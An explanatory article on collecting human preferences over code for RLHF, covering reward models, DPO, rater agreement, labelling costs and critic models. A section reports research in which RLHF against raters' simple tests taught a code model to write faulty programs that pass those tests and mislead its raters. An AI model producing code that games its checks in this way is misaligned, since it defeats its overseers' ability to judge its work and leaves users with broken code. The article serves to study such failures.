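# Collecting Human Preferences over Code: Cost, Rater Disagreement and the Choice of Pairs to Label

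## How preferences between pieces of code are collected and used

Preference data for code records which of two programs a person judges to be the better answer to a programming request. AI developers use it to train language models that write code, alongside automatic tests that run programs and check their output. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its predictions as the reward for further training of the code-writing model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This advantage is smaller for code because the person has to understand both programs and often run them, which makes each label slow and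 costly.

A preference pair consists of two candidate answers to the same request and a label marking the better one. The person who supplies the label is a rater, and an expert rater is one with professional programming experience.

### One request, two answers

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order. Two answers come back:

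```python
# Answer A
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result

# Answer B
def unique(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

Both functions turn [3, 1, 3, 2] into [3, 1, 2], so both pass a simple test. Answer A searches its result list for every new item, which takes about five billion comparisons on a list of 100,000 different items. Answer B is nearly instant on the same list, but it stops with an error if the items are themselves lists, which Answer A can handle. Some readers will find B cleaner, while others will have to look up whether a Python dictionary keeps its keys in order (it does, since version 3.7).

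A developer gets such a pair by sampling one model twice, with some randomness in the output, or by sending the request to two models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses the second method, with a pool of 17 models. Python accounts for 38% of its 8,857 code pairs and web code (JavaScript, HTML and CSS) for another 23%. The average answer is about 2,100 characters long and follows a request and earlier conversation of about 3,300, so a rater reads some 7,500 characters before choosing, much more than in the two functions above.

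Three to five raters judged each pair independently. For code, the project admitted only people with work experience in software engineering. They could search the web but could not use language models. The project told them to consider correctness, whether the code had enough comments to be readable, and whether it followed established coding styles. Each rater then chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with −1 and +1 marking a slight preference, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The scale has no zero, so raters could not call a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Simpler schemes record only which answer the rater preferred.

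To get the final label, Wang and colleagues kept the three grades closest to each other, discarded the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the mean. Suppose five experienced programmers compare the two functions above and give grades of +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. The three closest grades are +2, +2 and +1, and their mean of 1.67 rounds to a label of +2, which means Answer B is better. The label doesn't record that two of the five programmers preferred Answer A.

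### From labels to a reward model

A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score, which is a single number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and replace it with a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text, typically several thousand numbers, into the score. Raters choose the better of two answers rather than scoring each one, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices.

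The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A, it gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same request.

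The developer fits the model by adjusting it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the log-loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the choice the rater made.

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Probability of the rater's choice | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

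A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, while a label that contradicts the model's current scores adds a lot and changes those scores the most. The plain formula does not include the strength of the rater's preference. Wang and colleagues used a variant that multiplies each pair's loss by that strength, so a grade of 3 counts three times as much as a grade of 1.

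The formula also assumes that all raters judge answers on the same scale, with some random error. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. One fix is to give each rater a reliability parameter β that multiplies the score difference. With a difference of 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 62%. This helps with careless raters but does less for the two functions above, where a programmer who works with nested lists and one who works with very long lists may both be careful and still prefer different answers.

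Developers can also choose which pairs raters compare, for example those on which several reward models disagree most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) traces this rule to the original form of RLHF.

### Training the code model

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs a person for every answer. The code model writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

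average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. If raters tended to like comments, say, the reward model might score a program with a comment on every line very highly, and unrestrained training would produce exactly such programs.

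Wang and colleagues used the reward model trained on their labels to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Llama's score on the coding part of WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Training against an older reward model raised it to 57.6. Wang and colleagues' reward model had learned from general, scientific and code pairs together, so the code pairs cannot account for all of the gain.

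Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective above: for any reward function, one can write down the best possible model exactly. Its probability for an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(r/τ), divided by a constant that depends only on the request. Liu and colleagues set out the next step, which is to turn this equation round and express the reward through the two probabilities:

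r(answer) = τ × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a constant

The constant is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The developer puts the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r(A) − r(B) and minimises the same log-loss as before, this time by adjusting the code model itself. In the example, training on a label that prefers Answer B raises the model's probability of B relative to A, compared with the model before training.

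DPO is simpler and needs less compute, because it uses no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when labels are scarce or the assumptions fit badly, and that DPO is most attractive when the code model can capture the preferences well. Collecting expert labels on code seems closer to the first case, because those labels are expensive.

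### What tests settle and what they leave open

A machine could settle much of the disagreement over the two functions. A timing run would show that Answer A is slow on long lists, and a test with nested lists would break Answer B. Speed and correctness are checkable properties, meaning that a test, a measurement or an analyser can settle them, and developers of coding models rely heavily on such checks. *CodeScaler* (2026), which describes a reward model for code, sampled eight solutions to each problem, counted a solution as good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any, and obtained 52,574 preference pairs without human raters. In *M2.1*, a post about its coding model of that name, the AI company MiniMax explains that the share of tests passed can serve directly as the reward, without the noise of human labelling.

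Tests and timing can be used to judge code only if someone can run it. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, argue that this is a severe restriction, because most real-world code depends on other code. A function cut out of a company's billing system will not run without the rest of the system, its database and its settings. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, where the compiler works on whole modules, even a correct fragment often cannot be run alone. Developers can ask a language model to write the missing tests, but *Themis* reports that such methods often validate tests and solutions against each other, and that the resulting tests can be brittle or wrong. Measured running times are also noisy unless the machine is tightly controlled.

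Some qualities of code have no test. A reader has to judge whether a name is clear or whether a change fits the conventions of the rest of the codebase. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, likewise assigns functional correctness to test cases and subjective attributes, such as readability and idiomatic style, to models of human preference. Security and memory use fall between these two groups. Analysers catch some security faults, but Paul and colleagues note that these tools rely on surface patterns and miss vulnerabilities that depend on other components or on run-time behaviour.

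Human preference labels are a poor substitute for tests. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on their code pairs alone, it picked the correct program in only 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark that scores only correctness and on which guessing would give 50%. They suggest that this is because raters were told to weigh comments and style. Their results on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics and safety as well as code, are consistent with that explanation. The same model was right 94.0% of the time when the better answer was also longer or more elaborately formatted, but only 52.2% when the worse answer was. It seems to have learned much more about presentation than about substance. Wang and colleagues sensibly propose combining such labels with data on correctness.

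### Where human preference enters current training

Companies that train coding models largely on automatic rewards still describe goals based on human taste. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to train codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex coding agent, to run tests until they pass and to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters a codebase.) OpenAI does not explain in that sentence how it measured the match with human preferences.

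The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a model for its own product. The reward depends on correctness, succinctness and conformity to software engineering principles, with further rewards for coding style and communication. Staff watched for unwelcome habits during training, such as long chains of reasoning left in code comments, and occasionally added rewards to counter them. Rewards of this kind may be based on hand-labelled pairs or on rules written by a developer, but in both cases a person decided what good code looks like. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also puts versions of the model into service and turns users' responses into rewards.

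In a talk published by AI Engineer, a MiniMax speaker described the company's in-house developers "as reward models". They help to define tasks, identify the behaviour that programmers enjoy and trust, and evaluate the model's work. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest language models. Human preference therefore still has a role in training, but it is hard to tell from the companies' descriptions how much of it takes the form of labelled pairs and how much takes the form of rules or user behaviour.

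### Measuring whether raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It says nothing about accuracy, since two raters who overlook the same bug agree perfectly. It can also be high by chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs, each with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and choose as follows:

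| | Rater 2 prefers strong model's answer | Rater 2 prefers weak model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers strong model's answer | 82 | 8 |
| Rater 1 prefers weak model's answer | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 pairs. But each of them picks the strong model 90% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

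κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters share a general view of the two models, but they agree on individual pairs only slightly more than chance would predict.

Kappa depends on how one records the labels. If the display shuffles the answers and the labels are "left" or "right", each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and the same judgements yield a kappa of 0.68. This kappa corrects for raters who favour one side of the screen, but not for a habit they share, such as always favouring the longer program.

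Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when raters use grades. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty and equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. With quadratic weights the penalty is the squared distance between grades, so +3 against +2 gets a penalty of 1 and +3 against −3 gets 36. Wang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.897 for their code pairs and regard values above 0.8 as strong. They rightly credit this partly to their filtering. With the five invented grades from earlier (+2, +2, +1, −1, −2), the average squared distance between two raters is 6.6, and among the three grades that survive filtering it is 0.67. The kappa of 0.897 therefore describes only the labels left after filtering, and agreement among the raters before filtering was almost certainly lower.

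Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time on the items both have labelled. Krippendorff's alpha has the same general form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with categories, ranks or numbers. It suits projects in which a few raters from a large pool label each pair.

For numerical ratings, such as readability from 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the programs rather than from differences between raters or random error. If programs contribute a variance of 2, raters 0.5 and error 1.5, the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 2 / 4 = 0.5. Averaging four raters divides the rater and error variances by four, which raises the intraclass correlation to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Both numbers describe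 the same raters, so an intraclass correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a single rater or to an average.

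## What a careful comparison costs and how often it is right

Most preference datasets have no independent answer to which program is better, so nobody can check whether their raters are right. To avoid this problem, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave raters pairs for which a machine had already identified the better program. Their paper, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, is mainly about training preference models on synthetic pairs, but its human study measures how long a careful comparison takes and estimates how often the result is right.

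### Eighteen developers and three kinds of reference answer

The raters were 18 software developers. Two-thirds had a degree in computer science, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% described their own Python as advanced. Three of them judged each pair independently, and the majority verdict counted. For 1,219 pairs the reference answer came from a machine:

- In 660 pairs the question was correctness. One program was a human-written reference solution and the other was a language model's attempt that had failed at least one test.
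- In 352 pairs both programs were correct and the question was efficiency. The better program was the one that needed fewer processor instructions, a count that varies less from run to run than a stopwatch time.
- In 207 pairs the question was security. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, had found a vulnerability in one program. GPT-4o had written a repaired version, which the analyser then accepted.

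The researchers made the task easier than much real labelling. They left out pairs with no clear winner, and they built each efficiency pair from two solutions three steps apart in a ranking by speed. The correctness pairs came from collections of short exercises that a rater can run on any laptop. A rater who compares two similar answers to a vague request has less evidence for choosing between them.

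The reference answers have weaknesses too. In the security pairs, a rater's choice counts as right if it matches the analyser's, and such tools rely on surface patterns, as the previous section noted. In the correctness pairs, a person always wrote the good program and a model always wrote the bad one, so a rater who recognised a model's style could have chosen correctly without finding the bug. Nothing suggests that the raters did this.

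### Eight minutes per rater

A rater took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so the three raters together spent 23.4 minutes on each pair. One judgement in a hundred took longer than 26 minutes. Correctness pairs took 6.8 minutes per rater, and efficiency and security pairs took about 9. The raters' notes suggest this was partly because they could check correctness by running the programs, while efficiency and security required specialist knowledge. The average of these two times, weighted by the number of pairs in each group, is also 7.8 minutes. The overall average therefore seems to cover only the pairs with an answer determined by machine, and to exclude the comparisons that asked which program a developer would rather use.

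Raters can judge questions of taste much faster. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), software engineers compared pairs of short Python programs that solved the same problem and differed mainly in one respect, such as the number of comments. In a pilot they judged about 90 pairs an hour, twelve times as fast as in the 2024 study. They didn't need to look for bugs, and they could see on the screen how the programs differed.

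Raters were much slower when they had to write reasons. Mokhova and colleagues asked raters to explain their slight preferences and estimated a pace of six pairs an hour, or ten minutes per pair, even though each rater had already judged those pairs. A choice alone took 40 seconds. These pairs were the hardest to explain because the rater had barely preferred one program. Still, the difference is large enough that a developer should decide early whether it needs the reasons.

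### How often the majority was right

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues report that the majority verdict was 84.9% accurate on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security figure, which looks little better than guessing, depends heavily on how ties were scored. Raters could call two programs equal, and each such verdict earned half a point. They did so 73.9% of the time on the security pairs, which added 37 percentage points to the score whether or not they knew anything about security.

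The published figures include the contribution of ties, which can be subtracted. For security, subtracting the 37.0 points from ties from the published 59.7 leaves 22.7% of pairs on which the raters picked the safer program. Another 73.9% were ties, and the raters picked the vulnerable program on the remaining 3.4%. The same subtraction works for the other two questions.

| Question | Right | Called equal | Wrong | Right, among pairs not called equal |
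|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The raters mostly saw no difference between a vulnerable program and a safe one, and they seldom mistook the vulnerable one for the safe one. They were most often wrong about efficiency, choosing the slower program in about one pair in five, even though the researchers had picked pairs with a clear gap in speed.

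A pair that raters call equal usually drops out of the training data, so it wastes money but adds no false label, whereas a wrong verdict is included with the same weight as a right one. On these figures, security labels from generalist programmers are expensive and their efficiency labels are unreliable. They are fairly good at telling a correct program from a faulty one if they have the time and can run both.

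All these percentages are for the majority vote of three raters. If we ignore ties and assume that raters make mistakes independently, a majority that is right 93% of the time implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. For efficiency, a majority that is right 78% of the time implies about 70% for each rater. Real raters probably share some blind spots, in which case the second and third opinions add less and each rater's accuracy is closer to the majority's. Either way, one rater costs a third as much as three and is likely to be somewhat less accurate.

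Asking raters how sure they were and discarding low-confidence labels would not have removed any errors, because nobody reported low confidence on any of the three questions. Confidence was "very high" for 31.8% of judgements on correctness, 19.2% on security and 11.3% on efficiency, and "high" for all the rest. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues were surprised that raters were more confident about security than about efficiency but less accurate on security. With ties excluded, however, accuracy follows the same order as confidence, so the raters had some sense of which questions were harder for them.

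The study also compared its raters with language models from 2024. The best model on correctness, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, found the correct program in 68.9% of pairs, 16 points below the human majority, at about a hundredth of the cost. Mistral Large 2 beat the raters on both efficiency (81.2%) and security (99.5%). Several generations of models have followed, so the study doesn't show whether humans still lead on correctness in 2026. The near-perfect security score does suggest that the vulnerabilities were visible in the code to anyone who knew the patterns, and that the raters' many ties reflect a lack of specialist knowledge.

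### What expert raters earn

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the cost of comparing a pair at $6.10 by multiplying the time it took by California's minimum wage. That implies a rate of about $15.60 an hour, which is better read as a lower limit than as the going rate for experienced programmers.

Advertised rates are several times higher. Recruiters offer software engineers up to $120 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Postings for software engineers from Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, have ranged from $70 to $150 an hour. Mercor's listing *Software Engineering Expert* describes the work as grading model-written code on whether it handles unusual inputs, whether its complexity is justified and whether its tests check what they are supposed to.

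A broader sample gives lower figures. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) covers 221 advertised rates for coding work from 16 platforms, which typically range from $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. The site can earn commissions when readers sign up through its links, so it has an interest in making the work look attractive. Of its 350 open roles, 54 stated no hourly rate.

The average pay figures in the press mostly come from Mercor itself and cover doctors, lawyers and bankers as well as programmers. Fortune (2026) gave the company's average as $86 an hour in January, CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gave $105, and *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, gave $111. The Dagens PS article puts the average AI trainer's pay much lower, at about $31 an hour, according to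 data Mercor compiled from job sites. It also describes an offer of €26 an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3.

Research papers are a better guide to actual pay, though the projects are small. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole web services, paid two people with doctorates and at least three years of coding experience about $100 an hour to judge the quality of its tests. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark of translating data-science code between programming languages or libraries, paid $24 an hour to people with five to ten years of professional experience. Mokhova and colleagues paid €14 an hour for their quick judgements and about €15 for the written reasons. Experience alone doesn't determine pay, since the *RepoGenesis* raters may have had less of it than the *ORCA* group.

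In 2026, $100 an hour is a plausible rate of pay for experienced engineers recruited through a commercial platform, but advertised and actual pay vary enough that $60 is just as defensible. The AI developer hiring them will pay more than they receive, because the platform also has to cover its costs and take a margin.

### The price of a label that survives

The cost of a label depends on four quantities:

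cost per usable label = (raters per pair × hours per rater × hourly wage) / share of pairs kept

The division accounts for pairs that the developer pays raters to look at but later discards. If half the pairs yield no label, each label costs as much as rating two pairs.

In their 2024 study, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues collected pairs on open preference as well as pairs with an answer a machine could supply. For the preference pairs, they took 309 programming tasks from two benchmarks, had the model DeepSeek V2 write eight solutions to each, and selected the two solutions whose text differed most. Three raters then each chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw a tie. Of the 309 tasks, 145 (47%) produced a pair without conflicting preferences. The others were excluded, some because raters disagreed and some because they saw no difference. Three raters choosing at random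 would all pick the same program 25% of the time.

At $100 an hour, three raters who spend 7.8 minutes each cost $39. Dividing by 0.47 gives $83 per usable label. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Hourly pay | Where the rate comes from | Cost per pair judged | Cost per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.60 | Minimum wage, as the 2024 study assumed | $6 | $13 |
| $24 | Paid to experienced data scientists | $9 | $20 |
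| $60 | Median advertised rate for coding work | $23 | $50 |
| $100 | Paid to programmers with doctorates | $39 | $83 |
| $120 | Top advertised rate in Bloomberg's report | $47 | $100 |

A set as large as the 8,857 code pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $115,000 at the minimum wage and $736,000 at $100 an hour. These are not estimates of what NVIDIA paid, because its raters, answers and rules for discarding pairs were different.

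The calculation also combines a time and a percentage from different kinds of pairs. The 7.8 minutes seem to be for judgements of correctness, efficiency and security, while the 47% is for open preference. The $83 is too high if raters decide faster when they only have to say which program they would use, and too low if typical answers are longer than the exercises in the study.

A developer has more control over the share of pairs kept than over the other terms. It could accept the majority verdict whenever two of three raters agree. With no ties, every pair would then yield a label for $39. The stricter scheme spends another $44 per label to remove contested pairs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much those pairs would harm training. Wang and colleagues' rule of keeping the three closest grades falls between these two schemes in strictness. It tolerates one or two dissenters,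 but they removed a pair if even one rater judged neither answer valid. They published pairs whose average grade rounded to zero but didn't train the reward model on them, so even a published pair may not count as a usable label in the formula.

Developers who keep only the pairs on which all three raters agree can save a little by skipping the third rater when the first two disagree, since the pair will be discarded anyway. When three raters split two to one, the first two disagree in two cases out of three. If disagreement caused all the losses in the study, the developer could have skipped the third rater on about 35% of pairs and saved about 12% of the labelling cost. It would have to collect the judgements one after another, which takes longer.

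By the same formula, ties can be expensive. Three raters spending 9 minutes each on a security pair cost $45 at $100 an hour. They called 73.9% of the security pairs equal, so each pair with a verdict cost about $172, compared with $42 for correctness. Replacing them with security specialists at twice the hourly rate would be cheaper per verdict if the specialists worked at the same speed and could decide on more than about half of the pairs.

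### Longer changes and the work of agents

Much of the code that models write in 2026 is more involved than a short exercise. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, may change many files in an existing project. Comparing such changes takes far longer than eight minutes, although few projects publish their times and most of those that do timed a related task rather than the comparison itself.

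*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to the case at hand. Its three raters, each with at least three years of experience in machine learning, compared 40 pairs of plans and programs for evaluating AI agents. They had each agent's source code, records of its runs, and written criteria on five dimensions. A rater took 68 minutes per pair on average, so three raters would spend 3.4 hours on a pair, which costs $340 at $100 an hour. If again only 47% of pairs survived, a usable label would cost about $725. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the surviving share for work of this kind.

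Other studies also report times of about an hour per case. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark of agents that resolve reported software problems, three full-time professionals checked 946 verdicts of an automated judge against the problem description, a reference solution, the agent's changes and the logs. They completed about one case an hour. Raters at OpenAI needed about 50 minutes to write a critique of a piece of code. Outside programming, experts who compared work products from their own occupations for *GDPval* (2025) agreed with each other only 71% of the time, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison.

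The budget depends on how the rater spends the hour, because some of the work grows with the length of the answers and some does not. Reading time grows with length. At 1,200 characters a minute, an ordinary speed for prose, reading the 7,500 characters of a typical HelpSteer3-Preference pair once takes over six minutes, and few people read code as fast as prose.

In a large project, the rater also has to understand the code around the change. Expert annotators for *ContextBench* (2026) read problem reports and marked the parts of the project that a programmer would need to see to solve each problem. They had a reference solution to work from and spent 20 to 90 minutes on each problem, with an average of about 40 minutes. A rater who compares two proposed solutions probably needs less detail, but must still find out what the surrounding code does. This takes about as long for a change of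 five lines as for one of fifty.

Suppose a rater needs 40 minutes to understand the problem and 10 minutes to read and try each proposed solution. Comparing two solutions then takes an hour, two-thirds of which is spent understanding the problem. Ranking four solutions takes the same rater 80 minutes and yields six pairs, or about 13 minutes per pair. The six labels are less informative than six separate judgements, however, because they all depend on one reading of the problem, and a rater who has misunderstood it will get several of them wrong.

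Connections between files, as well as length, make larger tasks slower. The annotators for *ORCA* needed 20 minutes to translate a small piece of code and another 15 to check it. For a project with several files, they needed 90 minutes to translate the code and another 60 to check it. *ORCA* attributes the increase to fitting the files together, keeping data consistent from one stage to the next, and testing the whole. A line count will therefore underestimate this work for tightly connected programs.

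Code that depends on other software or special hardware also needs an environment to run in, and Liu, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a rater can't always infer the requirements from the code. An engineer can build the environment once and give every rater a copy. If this takes four hours at $100 an hour, it adds $400 to the cost of a single pair, but only $8 per pair if 50 pairs come from the same project. This is a strong reason to collect many pairs from a few projects, though the reward model will then be trained on less varied data.

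Training and testing raters also costs money, but the cost per pair falls as the number of pairs grows. In the study of agent evaluation, each rater attended a two-hour session with five practice cases and a round of calibration. At $100 an hour, the session alone would cost $600 for three people, which is $15 per pair for 40 pairs or 60 cents per pair for 1,000. Mokhova and colleagues gave candidates a 15-minute test at €28 an hour and admitted only those who answered all eight questions correctly, so each accepted rater cost €7 plus a share of the fees for those who failed.

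When a project is very large, a developer can also limit how long raters spend inspecting it. *ContextBench* did this for exceptionally large or complex codebases, where it expected long inspections to bring diminishing returns. A time limit makes the cost of a label predictable, but the rater may have to decide before understanding all the relevant code.

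## Faulty code that raters accept, and help from critic models

Raters who must choose before they understand the code sometimes prefer a program that does not work. As the previous section showed, this happens even with short exercises that raters can run. One possible remedy is a critic model, a language model that points out faults in code for a human rater to consider.

### How a faulty program wins a comparison

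Suppose a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```python
# Answer A
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# Answer B
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both return [[], [], []] when n is 3, so a rater who looks only at the result will see no difference and may prefer B because it is shorter. But B's result contains the same inner list three times, so appending 7 to the first one produces [[7], [7], [7]], where Answer A would produce [[7], [], []]. The rater would have to modify one of the lists to see the fault. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses this fault as an example.

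A few quick tests can easily miss such faults. If a fault affects one input in ten, three random inputs will all miss it 73% of the time. Raters probably miss it more often, because they tend to try small, ordinary inputs.

Some faults are visible in the code, but only to a rater who knows the library or the type of attack. In another of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a function should open files only inside the folder /safedir, so it checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". It correctly accepts /safedir/notes.txt and refuses /home/notes.txt, but it also accepts /safedir_old/passwords.txt, which is in a different folder. A rater who has never seen this mistake has no reason to try such a path.

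That program's appearance also makes raters more likely to accept it. ChatGPT gave it tidy variable names and put the comment "Check if the file is within the safe directory" above the faulty line. The comment describes what the line should do, but a rater in a hurry may assume that the line does it.

### Training against raters' simple tests

If raters check programs with a few simple tests, training a model on their approval will reward programs that pass such tests, correct or not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a small code model. They used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

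In a pilot, Wen and colleagues' raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters with a rule that gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The rule's rewards correlated with real raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

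Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, among all verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Faulty programs that raters accepted as correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

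Raters approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although correctness barely changed. The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares faulty answers to the same problems.

Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on tests. In one case the original model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, but the rater's own tests found errors only in the original model's program.

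The reward in this experiment came from a rule, so the result shows what happens when training targets raters' testing habits directly. An ordinary preference dataset, whose raters also consider style and explanations, might have a weaker effect. The model had only seven billion parameters, and with ten raters the increase in error was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In a control run, training against all the tests raised correctness, and the resulting faulty programs misled raters far less often. The effect therefore probably came from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

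Wen and colleagues' raters judged programs one at a time. To apply the figures to preference pairs, suppose that a rater always judges a correct program to be correct and picks at random when both programs look correct. The faulty program would then win 15% of comparisons with a correct one at the acceptance rate before training, and 24% at the rate after training.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

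Tests miss faults too, and experienced reviewers can catch some of them. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares tests with reviewers on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Automatic tests decide whether a model's patch (its proposed change to the code) solves each problem. METR asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed 95 problems from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

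The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They had no automatic checks to run, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. They also had instructions to ignore missing tests.

They accepted only a third to a half of the patches that had passed, depending on the model. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. The reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in code quality, where the older model had failed the tests.

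METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these and rejected about 15. This is the study's most useful result for anyone who collects expert labels, because it shows how much expert verdicts vary even on good code.

Not all the rejections were mistakes. A project's standards can change over the years, and the maintainers lacked their usual tools. On average, they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so the disagreements seem to have been mainly over finishing touches. But 68% would be too high if maintainers recognised some patches from the project's history, which they might have.

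METR corrects for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the correction, roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would still be rejected. The correction is uncertain because the 68% human acceptance rate is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and across that range the adjusted score in the example would vary from 62% down to 42%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

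The 32% rejection rate probably overstates the noise in preference pairs, because two maintainers may set different thresholds for accepting a patch and still agree on which of two patches is better. But these maintainers knew their projects well and were reviewing small changes (the human patches averaged about 17 lines). A hired rater who has never seen the project is unlikely to be more consistent.

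### Training a model to find faults

OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese et al., 2024) is a critic model built from GPT-4. Given a request and an answer, it writes a critique that quotes parts of the code and comments on each. Training a critic on human preferences brings back the original difficulty, since a rater who can't find a fault in a program also can't tell whether a critique has missed it.

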